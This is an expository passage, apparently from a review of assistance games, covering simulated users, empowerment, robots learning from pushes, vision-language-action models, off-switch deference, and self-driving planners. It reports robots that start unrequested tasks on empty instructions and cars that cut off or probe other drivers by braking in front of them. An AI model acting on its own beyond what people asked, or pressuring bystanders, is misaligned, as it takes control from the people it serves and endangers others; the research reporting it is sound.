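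Role-playing models also lose track of their assigned goals. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates of 10–40% in following them. One simulated user accepted a refund in store credit, contrary to its instructions. In an assistance game, this corresponds to a person whose behaviour no longer depends on θ, so an assistant that learns from it will learn the wrong relationship between behaviour and θ.

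Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested what this does to the assistant. Their set-up is very close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. A simulated user has an intent that the assistant cannot see, and judges who can see it score the conversation. Suh and colleagues trained the same small assistant with different simulated users, then compared each version with the original on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. An assistant no better than the original would win 50% of the time:

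| Simulated user during training | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55% |
| Role-playing model, given real opening messages | 60% |
| Role-playing model, given a personality | 61% |
| The same, with a newer and larger model | 63% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users, 7 billion parameters | 68% |
| The same, 14 billion parameters | 68% |
| The same, 32 billion parameters | 75% |

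More realistic role-play helped somewhat, but using a larger model for it made no significant difference. Among fine-tuned models, the largest gave a clear improvement. A stronger role-playing model probably writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely. Unlike in some of the earlier experiments, better prediction of people led to better assistance.

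The same pattern appeared when 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58% of the time. They preferred the one trained with simple role-play to the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. That assistant had scored well with the simulated user from its training, so a developer who tested it only with that user would have thought the training had worked.

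The improvement was largest in creative writing and editing. The two kinds of training did not differ significantly in maths and programming, where a right answer depends less on what the user is like. The training data came from conversations in 2023 and 2024 with much weaker assistants, and people may behave differently with better ones. The "intents" are a language model's summaries of what users seemed to want, so an assistant trained this way learns to satisfy that interpretation, which will be wrong if users did not get what they wanted or asked for the wrong thing.

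### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers avoid inferring objectives and try to expand what people can do. The usual measure is *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's action carries about what happens next. For an action a and a later state s⁺, it is the average of

log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)],

which is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the person does.

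Suppose someone chooses at random between four corridors that lead to different rooms. Their choice determines where they end up, so it carries 2 bits of information. If boxes block two of the corridors, they stay where they are half the time, and the figure falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will clear the boxes without needing to know which room the person wants.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate a person's empowerment, E, in larger problems. They also proved that the person's average reward is at least (e/β)√E if planning looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, with rationality coefficient β, and can reach every state. It also averages over a distribution of objectives that favours no state over any other. This is a strange prior, because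 it treats a person as equally likely to want a tidy kitchen or a burning one.

In three Overcooked kitchens with simulated human partners, the paper's assistant outscored one that tried to infer the reward, by 72 to 60, 8.4 to 6.0 and 91 to 39. Even an assistant that acted at random scored 69 in the third kitchen, so the reward-inferring method may have been a weak comparison.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code completion. An assistant that writes too much often makes a decision the programmer would have made differently. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop when there is a real choice to make. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the training example ends before the combined probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold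 of 0.8 and probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three pieces have a combined probability of 0.92, and adding the fourth would reduce it to 0.46. The assistant therefore learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer Empower to an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the code they had accepted from Empower. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person, compared with 333. All the tasks were competition-style programming puzzles.

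However, predictability is only a rough proxy for empowerment. The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft also acted only when it was confident of the person's next move, and it built 2.3% of the house. Finishing someone's line of code saves typing, but an assistant that does only what is obvious can't contribute much to a task whose goal has to be worked out.

People also often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and an assistant should not discourage them from having one. An assistant in an assistance game could learn the couple's preference from their behaviour. An assistant that maximises empowerment has a fixed objective, so it cannot learn that the couple prefer fewer options.

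Expanding one person's options can restrict someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. The paper tests assistants in randomly generated grid worlds with a user and a bystander. In 27–96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions, the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant that was not trying to help the user did. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants were not always worse.

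*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the usual measure of human empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. It proposes a different measure of power that covers all three. Assistance games have the same problems with human models, objectives and groups, so an assistant still faces them even if it doesn't infer what people want.

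Empowerment may still be useful as a check on other methods. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found signs that they can disempower people. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction may unintentionally encourage this. An assistant that tracked both its users' apparent wishes and their ability to act for themselves could detect when the two conflicted.

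### What the theorems say about a trained network

The proof that an assistant does no harm on average relies on the assistant always being able to do nothing, and it also holds when the human's policy is fixed. An assistant that played the exact best response in the Minecraft game would therefore leave the simulated person no worse off, averaged over the houses in the prior, than they would be without it.

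Training does not guarantee that the network finds the best response, or even one better than doing nothing. With one version of PPO, the simulated person and the assistant together completed 68.2% of the house, less than the 70.8% the person completed alone. AssistanceZero did much better, but the evidence for this is experimental.

The guarantee also doesn't carry over from a simulated person to a real one unless the two behave extremely similarly. Suppose their probabilities of acting differ by at most 0.1% in every situation. The standard bound on the chance that their sessions turn out differently adds up these differences over every step. A session can last 1,500 steps, so the bound can reach 1.5, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The actual difference may be small and harmless, but this argument can't establish that.

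REVOIR comes with a proof similar to Good's result about free information. But its expected rewards rely on a language model's guesses about what the user might want and how they would answer, so the proof doesn't help if those guesses are wrong.

The evidence is weakest for deference. The off-switch theorem requires a correct prior, which a network's probabilities only approximate. AssistanceZero tends to overfit to recent houses, and this kind of error could make an assistant too confident to defer. The Minecraft game has no off switch, so the experiments do not test whether the assistant would let someone use one.

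Developers can test whether an assistant helps people, which the theorem cannot guarantee, by comparing how people do with and without it. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this comparison with sixteen people building houses, and the assistant helped. A different group of users or a different kind of task would need a new test.

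## Robots that share space with people

In the Minecraft game, placing a wrong block loses a point, and removing it takes one action. But a robot that knocks a mug off a shelf and breaks it can't undo the damage by learning more about θ. The robot also has less time to choose each action. In Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, a fast network issues movement commands 200 times a second while a slower network works on goals. Movement is continuous, so the robot has to choose among infinitely many paths instead of a short list of actions. It may also share the room with people who never asked for its help. Someone who dislikes what it is doing may well push it instead of typing a message.

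### A push as evidence

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug to a table, and a person next to it pushes the arm down because they think the mug would break if it fell from that height. Robots that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way to the push but rises again as soon as the person lets go, so they have to hold it down all the way to the table.

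Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. In their model, the reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_H‖²

Here φ lists features of the movement, such as how close the mug is to the table, and θ holds the weight the person gives to each. The force of the push is u_H, and λ sets how much the person's effort counts against the reward. Since the robot can't see θ, this is a POMDP, and solving it exactly would take far too long. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, an extended version of the work, point out that solvers could not find exact solutions even to a toy problem of this kind within a second. The robot therefore uses a shortcut:

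1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and takes the result as the path the person wants.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned path, ξ_R, and along the bent path, ξ_H.
3. It changes its estimate of θ in proportion to the difference: new θ̂ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), where Φ stands for the totals and α for the learning rate.
4. It plans a new path with the new estimate.

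If closeness to the table totals 2 along the planned path and 5 along the bent one, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot then stays low after the person lets go, and does the same over a second table further on. The arm stays slightly stiff so that people can feel where it is heading and judge whether to push again.

Ten people at Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on an arm with seven joints. They had to make it hold a cup upright, carry the cup lower and keep it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the intended one. They also rated both robots on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

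| | Robot that springs back | Robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The comparison somewhat favors the learning robot, because a robot that cannot learn is bound to score badly on understanding. The researchers also chose the objectives and showed participants the path they should aim for. In each task the robot had to learn only one weight, for a feature specified in advance.

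When a robot has several unknown weights to learn, an imprecise push can teach it the wrong thing. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup, and the robot concludes that they want it tilted. Losey and colleagues have the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves had to correct this robot at 3.56 moments on average, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated every weight. In a study with twelve people, updating one weight at a time gave better estimates when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, this robot learned the height less accurately than the one that updated every weight, but was less likely to spoil its correct setting for the angle. Neither robot can learn about a feature missing from its list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective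 Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses that case.

The shortcut also discards much of what makes an assistance game attractive. The robot keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a range of possibilities, and it plans as if it were about to learn the true value, so it never has a reason to ask. Losey and colleagues compared the shortcut in simulation with a slower method that tracks probabilities, and the shortcut's regret was only slightly higher, at 0.62 against 0.55. But the slower method also plans as if θ were about to become known, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a robot loses by never asking.

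### Damage nobody mentioned

People usually push a robot when they can see it doing something wrong, and by then it may already have broken something. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The robot still has evidence of what she wants, because Alice has been living in the room and the vase is intact.

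The method considers every way Alice could have behaved before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that end with the room as it is now:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | θ)

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state, s₀, most probable. For example, suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would walk into it on half of their trips across the room, and someone who did care never would. If the odds that Alice cares start out even, one trip that leaves the vase intact makes them 2 to 1, and ten such trips make them 1,024 to 1. A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one is evidence about every earlier trip. Walking on a carpet leaves it unchanged, so the robot can't tell from the carpet whether Alice minds people walking on it.

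In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues compared their method with following the instruction literally and with two general rules against side effects. One rule penalises any change to the room, and the other penalises actions that make future states unreachable.

| Test | Literal | No changes | Keep states reachable | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
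| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that tries to prevent change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the last test, Alice would never have gone near the vase whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase is no evidence of her preferences and the robot walks straight through it. Oddly, the robot avoids this vase if it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers routes that would have led her to the vase.

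The method needs to know a good deal in advance:

- how the world works, since otherwise it can't separate what people did from what would have happened anyway;
- which features might matter, with "number of broken vases" already on the list;
- roughly how long people have been acting in the room. If the robot assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to leave alone, but it underrates tasks, because someone who picked two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much.

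In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell cites this work for the claim that a robot unsure of people's preferences will generally be "minimally invasive". The far-away vase is a counterexample. The robot's estimate for breaking it is close to zero, so the robot will break it to save a small distance. An earlier robot entered lava for a similar reason, because it averaged over good and bad values for lava. A vase that arrived this morning or a visitor's bag on the floor would be equally at risk, because neither has been there long enough for its survival to be evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues add that people want oxygen in the air, but the method would not infer this because nobody put it there.

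A clumsy robot can also damage things it knows to leave intact. At the World Humanoid Robot Games' first household event, in August 2026, some robots scratched a wardrobe and a washing machine, and others pulled off door handles, according to 师天浩观察's *机器人进家门？价格不能超过冰箱* (2026). They would probably have done so even with a perfect estimate of θ.

### Caution when predictions fail

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, consider a small drone that has to cross a room where someone is walking. Its top speed in any one direction is a quarter of walking pace, so it can't rely on dodging at the last moment. It predicts the person's steps with the Boltzmann model, in which θ is now their destination. Its predictions go wrong when the person steps around spilled coffee that the drone doesn't know about.

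Like the robot arm that detected when none of its objectives fitted, the drone treats β as unknown and uses its estimate to judge how reliable its predictions are. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates the probabilities after every step the person takes. It predicts that the person will walk straight to their goal if β is high, but that they could be almost anywhere within walking distance if β is low, so it then keeps further away.

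Suppose a step straight ahead is worth 1 more than a step to either side. The model gives a step to the left a probability of about 0.005% at β = 10 and 33% at β = 0.05, so a single sidestep shifts the odds towards the lower value by a factor of about 7,200. But if the person had first taken ten straight steps, the odds in favour of β = 10 would already have risen to about 42,000 to 1, and β = 10 would remain more likely even after the sidestep. The drone therefore gradually discounts older steps. Otherwise, a long spell of predictable walking would slow its reaction to the first unexpected step.

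The planner rejects any point where the person has more than a 1% chance of being in the way. It also allows for the drone's own errors by treating the drone as a box sized to the furthest it can stray from its plan, a distance calculated in advance.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. When people walked straight to a goal included in the drone's model, adjusting β made little difference. When they stepped around the coffee, the drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When they headed for a goal missing from the model, it came no closer to them than the other drones and was several seconds faster. Being cautious only when needed can therefore save time. However, the people in these recordings were not reacting to the drone, and the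 model assumes that people never do.

The 1% limit applies to the riskiest single moment of a flight, so 20 moments at 1% each could add up to a total risk of 20%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to compensate. Even the drone's most cautious prediction assumes that people either stand still or walk at about one metre per second, so it might not cover a running child. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same β to decide how wide a range of human actions a robot should guard against.

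### Avoiding collisions is not the same as helping

The drone's destination is fixed before it takes off, and it learns where the person is going but not what they want it to do. Its guarantee limits the probability of a collision, whereas the guarantee of benefit in assistance games concerns the average outcome.

Safety and benefit do not imply each other. A drone that never flies is safe but helps nobody, and one that flies safely to the wrong room is not much better. Conversely, suppose a robot provides help worth 1 a day but hits someone once in 1,000 days, doing 500 worth of harm. Its average value is still about 0.5 a day, so it counts as beneficial, though few people would want it in their home.

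The collision guarantee is much easier to work with because engineers can state it in terms of positions and speeds, without knowing anyone's preferences beyond a dislike of being hit. It also covers bystanders, whose interests don't appear in the reward of a game with one person. But it doesn't suit every robot. One that helps people out of bed has to touch them, and whether the touch is welcome depends on the person.

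### Objectives in today's general-purpose robots

The general-purpose robots of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't estimate θ. Many run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models to imitate demonstrations. Figure also uses first-person video that people record at home, as *Project Go-Big* describes. Such a robot aims for whatever the demonstrators were doing in similar scenes with similar instructions.

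In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had collected no data. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on human behaviour. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) notes that only fully completed tasks counted. The test didn't measure whether the people living there wanted their beds made, or made that way.

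Instructions are meant to tell a robot what a person wants, but they influence its behaviour less than one would expect. *LangForce* (2026) compared a full model with one that received no instructions. In three sets of tasks where each scene went with a single task, the model without instructions succeeded 86.0–99.6% of the time and the full model 92.0–98.8%. In a fourth set, where the same kitchen could call for any of several tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time and the full model 97.4%. High scores on the first three sets are therefore weak evidence that a robot uses its instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that researchers could read the type of instruction from a network's late layers with over 99% accuracy, even though the instruction type hardly changed the robot's behaviour.

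In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language-action (VLA) models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six started moving in all 200 trials, and five of them completed a task in 30.5–94.0% of trials. Two versions of Nvidia's GR00T also completed unrequested tasks in 61–73% of trials when the instruction described something impossible. A real robot could receive an empty or meaningless instruction if its speech recognition failed or it overheard an unrelated conversation.

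The cause seems to be the training data, in which every example pairs an instruction with a movement. Some developers even delete the moments when the robot stands still. Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six models.
- A gate compared the movements planned with and without the instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. It worked for five of the six when the input described no task.
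- Retraining one model with examples of holding still prevented it from completing tasks nobody had specified. But it kept the arm reliably in place in only one of three training runs, and the model still started moving when asked for something impossible.

These models never weigh acting against doing nothing, so the proof that an assistant does no harm on average cannot apply to them.

Some newer systems can deal with unclear requests. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2025 survey, describes several that work out the missing information from the scene. It also describes AskToAct, which learns when to ask for that information by training on deliberately incomplete requests. The robot in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) responds to "I'm thirsty" by exploring its surroundings for a cup or a drink. It planned correctly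 over 80% of the time in simulated and real settings. *CLARA* (2026) asks questions about vague requests and produced results closer to what users meant, but it has not yet been extended to robots moving through real environments.

These methods respond to vague instructions, whereas REVOIR responds to how serious a mistake would be. The instruction "Clear the table" is not vague, but a robot that obeys it may throw away someone's notes.

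Household robots still rely partly on human operators. 1X sells a household robot called NEO for $20,000, but Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. 师天浩观察 repeats online reports that an employee takes over when NEO meets an unfamiliar chore, and can then see the customer's living room. The robot is then deferring to the operator rather than to the customer, whose preferences matter. Factories need operators less because someone can state the robot's objective in one sentence. At a Siemens plant in Nanjing, robots move 23-kilogram boxes on a 120-second cycle with a success rate above 94%.

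### When stopping does harm

Many of these difficulties come from the theory, so faster computers and better motors would not solve them. A list of features can omit what matters, whether the assistant is a robot arm or a chatbot. A robot that mistakes an accidental push for a correction has the wrong model of the human. If a visitor shoves the robot out of the way, the update rule treats the shove as information about the owner's objective, which is another form of the problem of several people with different objectives.

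The harm that stopping can cause is more specific to robots. The no-harm proof assumes that doing nothing is always harmless. But an arm that freezes while holding a tilted cup keeps spilling, a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a humanoid that halts in a doorway blocks it.

This weakens the case for deference too. In the earlier off-switch example, an action was worth +4 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, and the machine should wait for a person who errs less than 27% of the time. Now suppose the robot is already moving, so that being stopped costs 3. With a person who errs with probability ε, leaving the decision to them is worth

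2.6(1 − ε) − 3.6ε = 2.6 − 6.2ε,

which beats the 2.0 from carrying on regardless only if ε is below about 10%. Engineers can restore some of the margin by designing movements that the robot can interrupt safely at any point, such as carrying the cup upright and low.

Limited time makes this harder, because planning for an assistance game is generally too slow to do while the robot is running. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* suggests that if its block-building robot saw someone do something unlikely under every goal, it would usually do nothing. Doing nothing is sensible when the task is building with blocks, but a robot carrying hot coffee past a child needs a safer fallback than standing still.

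## Self-driving cars

Russell counts driving as an early success, although a car at motorway speed has little time to hesitate. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, published in Science Focus, he wrote that colleagues had already applied the same approach to "self-driving cars interacting with human drivers". He didn't name the work, but the best match is a planner that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built at Berkeley and described in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016).

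### Planning through another driver's response

The usual approach at the time was to predict where other drivers would go and stay out of their way. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, points out that a car like this may never merge onto a busy motorway and can get stuck at a four-way stop. It doesn't expect anyone to make room, although people often do. The planner by Sadigh and colleagues takes their reactions into account:

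1. It learns a driver's objective by IRL from driving in a simulator. The objective is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars.
2. For each movement u_R that the car could make, it predicts the response that suits this driver best: u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(u_R, u_H).
3. It chooses the movement that turns out best for the car after the driver has responded: u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)).
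4. The car carries out the first moment of this plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

This is a leader–follower game, in which the driver responds to the car's plan without trying to influence it. Dragan gives three reasons for not solving the full game: the computation is intractable, players with different objectives have many possible equilibria to choose from, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks.

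The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of another driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to make them move to a third. At a junction, it edged backwards, which led the other driver to go first.

Ten licensed drivers then drove alongside the car in a simple simulator. The researchers gave the car an extra reward for the effect they wanted, such as a low speed for the other driver. The drivers slowed down, moved over or went first significantly more often than when the car had no such reward. This shows that a car can influence people, but the researchers didn't examine whether the drivers were better off or minded being influenced.

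It is also a weaker success for assistance games than Russell's remark suggests. An assistant learns what a person wants in order to provide it, whereas this car learned what another driver wanted in order to predict how they would react to its plans. Engineers wrote the car's own fixed objective by hand. The work supports using IRL to predict people, but it doesn't test a machine that is uncertain about its own objective.

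The planner also relied on several simplifications. The model came from one person's driving, covered one other car at a time, and assumed that the other driver knew what the car was about to do. The planner used only the most likely response, which can be dangerous. Suppose that merging is worth 3 to the car and a collision costs 100. If the other driver will brake, merging is worth 3. But if 5% of drivers are looking at their phones and won't brake, it is worth

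0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15,

so the car should stay in its lane. Merging pays only if fewer than about 3% of drivers would fail to brake.

### Finding out who is driving

The car could find out first. If it can edge towards the next lane at a cost of 0.2, see whether the driver reacts, and return safely if they don't, the plan is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.65. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a planner that does this. It keeps a probability for each type of driver, here attentive or distracted, and updates these by Bayes' rule. Its reward has two parts:

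reward = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × (reward for driving well)

H(b) is the entropy of the car's beliefs, which measures how uncertain they are, so the first part rewards the car for learning. λ sets how much weight ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, gets relative to learning. The car learns most from movements to which the two types would react differently. If it stays in its lane, both types keep driving, so it learns almost nothing.

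Eight people tried this in the simulator, sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into a junction. It identified their state significantly more accurately than a car that only observed them. When it found that the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply or backed up to make space. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined this method with the original planner.

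This is closer to an assistance game, because the car is uncertain about a person and acts to learn more. But it models a distracted driver as a normal driver who puts less weight on avoiding collisions, so someone reading a text message looks like someone who doesn't much mind crashing. Although the model can still predict that this person will brake late, an assistant that used it to decide how to help them would make the serious mistake of treating a lapse of attention as a preference, as in Russell's chess example.

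The method also assumes that a driver's state doesn't change, although Sadigh and colleagues note that probing a defensive driver could make the driver more aggressive. They had not tested whether people accept being probed. Many people would probably object to a car that brakes in front of them to see if they are paying attention.

### What a crash should cost

All these planners need an objective for the car itself. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 research papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. They propose eight checks for a reward function:

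| Check | What they found in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does it reward particular behaviour instead of results? | 13 of 19 papers did so, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept a sensible amount of risk? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
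| Can a program exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one car hugged the centre of a race track |
| Is anything missing? | Leaving out passengers' comfort, for instance, permits jerky driving |
| Does it count anything twice? | A crash penalty and a repair bill can both cover the same dent |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
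| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | 9 of 10 left out something important |

A failure on any of the first four checks is a definite problem, while the last four are warnings.

To see how the second and third checks work, suppose a program earns 1 point for each kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it scores 5 − 3 = 2, which is better than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Raising the penalty to 100 fixes the ranking, because the crash now scores −95. But the program still does better on average by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 100 kilometres, and few people would accept a crash rate close to that.

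Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published reward functions and compared the results with American crash statistics. Their least demanding human benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they roughly estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even by the strictest reward function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this driver would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

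Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties light during training. A program that can't yet drive may learn from a heavy penalty never to move, much as the untrained Minecraft assistant learned to leave the blocks alone. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers could start with a more competent program, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its proper level during training. Designers who keep the penalty light because it trains well are giving the car a different objective from the one they intended.

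These were research programs, and the findings don't show that any company's cars had such objectives. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on designing rewards for driving. It adds that the same limitations affect the objective functions in systems with separate modules for planning and control.

The results support Russell's case against fixed objectives, since experts in a well-studied field wrote objectives that no passenger would accept. But the results don't show that learning the objective from people would be enough. A learned reward function can also omit something or penalize crashes too little, so it needs the same checks. Crashes are rare in ordinary driving, so recordings of it provide little evidence of how much worse a crash is than a near miss.

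### Other people's objectives

Dragan writes that a self-driving car shares its passenger's objective but not those of other drivers, who are trying to reach their own destinations. The car's interaction with other drivers therefore falls outside the basic game, in which the players share a reward.

A designer could still treat the passenger as the only person in the game and everyone else as part of the environment. The car would then give a cyclist's interests only as much weight as the passenger does. It would also have little evidence of what the passenger wants, because someone who states a destination and looks out of the window reveals almost nothing about how they would trade speed against comfort.

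Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, respond to a problem that Sadigh and colleagues' kind of planner creates. Cars that predict people's reactions have begun to cut them off, because the planner has worked out that they will brake. Sun and colleagues add a cost for inconveniencing the other driver:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ × max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_H is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation. λ now sets how courteous the car is. The extra term penalizes the car for making the other driver worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't reward it for making them better off. In simulations, a courteous car left a larger gap when merging and waited for oncoming traffic before turning left. The term also helped reproduce recorded human driving, so people seem to be somewhat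 courteous too.

The result can depend entirely on the alternative. Suppose a person wants to turn right into a road where the car is approaching. Letting them go first costs the car 2, while making them wait costs them 3. With λ = 1, the outcomes are:

| Alternative situation | Penalty for going first | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 3 | Gives way |
| The car does all it can to help the person | 3 | Gives way |
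| The car keeps its present speed | 0 | Goes first |

In the last row, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the car counts as causing no inconvenience. Each person's preferences are the same in every row. The designer has decided who has a claim to the road, a decision normally left to traffic law.

λ is a choice too. Researchers could learn it from human drivers, but people may want automated cars to be more considerate than drivers are now. Sun and colleagues suggest setting it higher when the car is empty. Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in a car's behaviour, including pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and note that values and driving culture vary by region. The rules for combining preferences discussed earlier apply here, but none of them supplies the weights.

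The law also limits what the car may do for any of these people. A passenger who is late may want to exceed the speed limit, and a car that learned from ordinary drivers would find plenty of evidence that people want to speed. Engineers can rule out illegal actions before the car weighs anyone's preferences, but they have to specify each rule correctly. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed school buses while children were getting on or off, and Waymo recalled its software. Everyone wanted the cars to stop, so passengers' preferences did not cause the failure.

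### Handing back the wheel

Deferring to a person is usually cautious in an assistance game, but it may be dangerous in a car, even when that person is an adult. Many driver-assistance systems steer and brake but expect the driver to take over when something goes wrong. Popular Science's *New study* reported research suggesting that people may falter when they have to take over. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation.

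Suppose that in an emergency the car's own plan leads to a crash 2% of the time. An alert driver would crash 1% of the time, and one who has been reading would crash 10% of the time. If the driver is alert with probability p, handing over is safer only when

0.01p + 0.10(1 − p) < 0.02,

which requires p to be above about 89%. As in the partially observable off-switch game, the car can do best without asking, because a driver who has just looked up may know nothing that it doesn't.

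Relying on the car may also make people worse drivers. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* that constant assistance can make people over-reliant and let their skills stagnate. They built a coach for drone racing that sometimes steps back and lets the learner fail. In a study with 33 people, it cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other methods. The learner is rewarded for flying well now and the coach for how well the learner would fly alone, so this isn't an assistance game either. A car on a public road can't safely let its driver fail the way a coach can in a simulator.

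Robotaxis avoid the handover because they have no driver, and they usually respond to trouble by pulling over and stopping. This is safe in most situations, but the car has to recognise when it isn't. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Learning more about human preferences would not have helped, because the software's error was about where she was.

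### The cars on the road in 2026

No company has shown that its cars solve an assistance game, and no public evidence shows that any deployed car keeps a range of hypotheses about what its passengers want. Driving systems commonly track uncertainty about where other road users will go, but this is uncertainty about facts rather than about the car's own objective. Sadigh wrote in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the industry usually overlooked even the car's influence on other people and treated them as moving obstacles.

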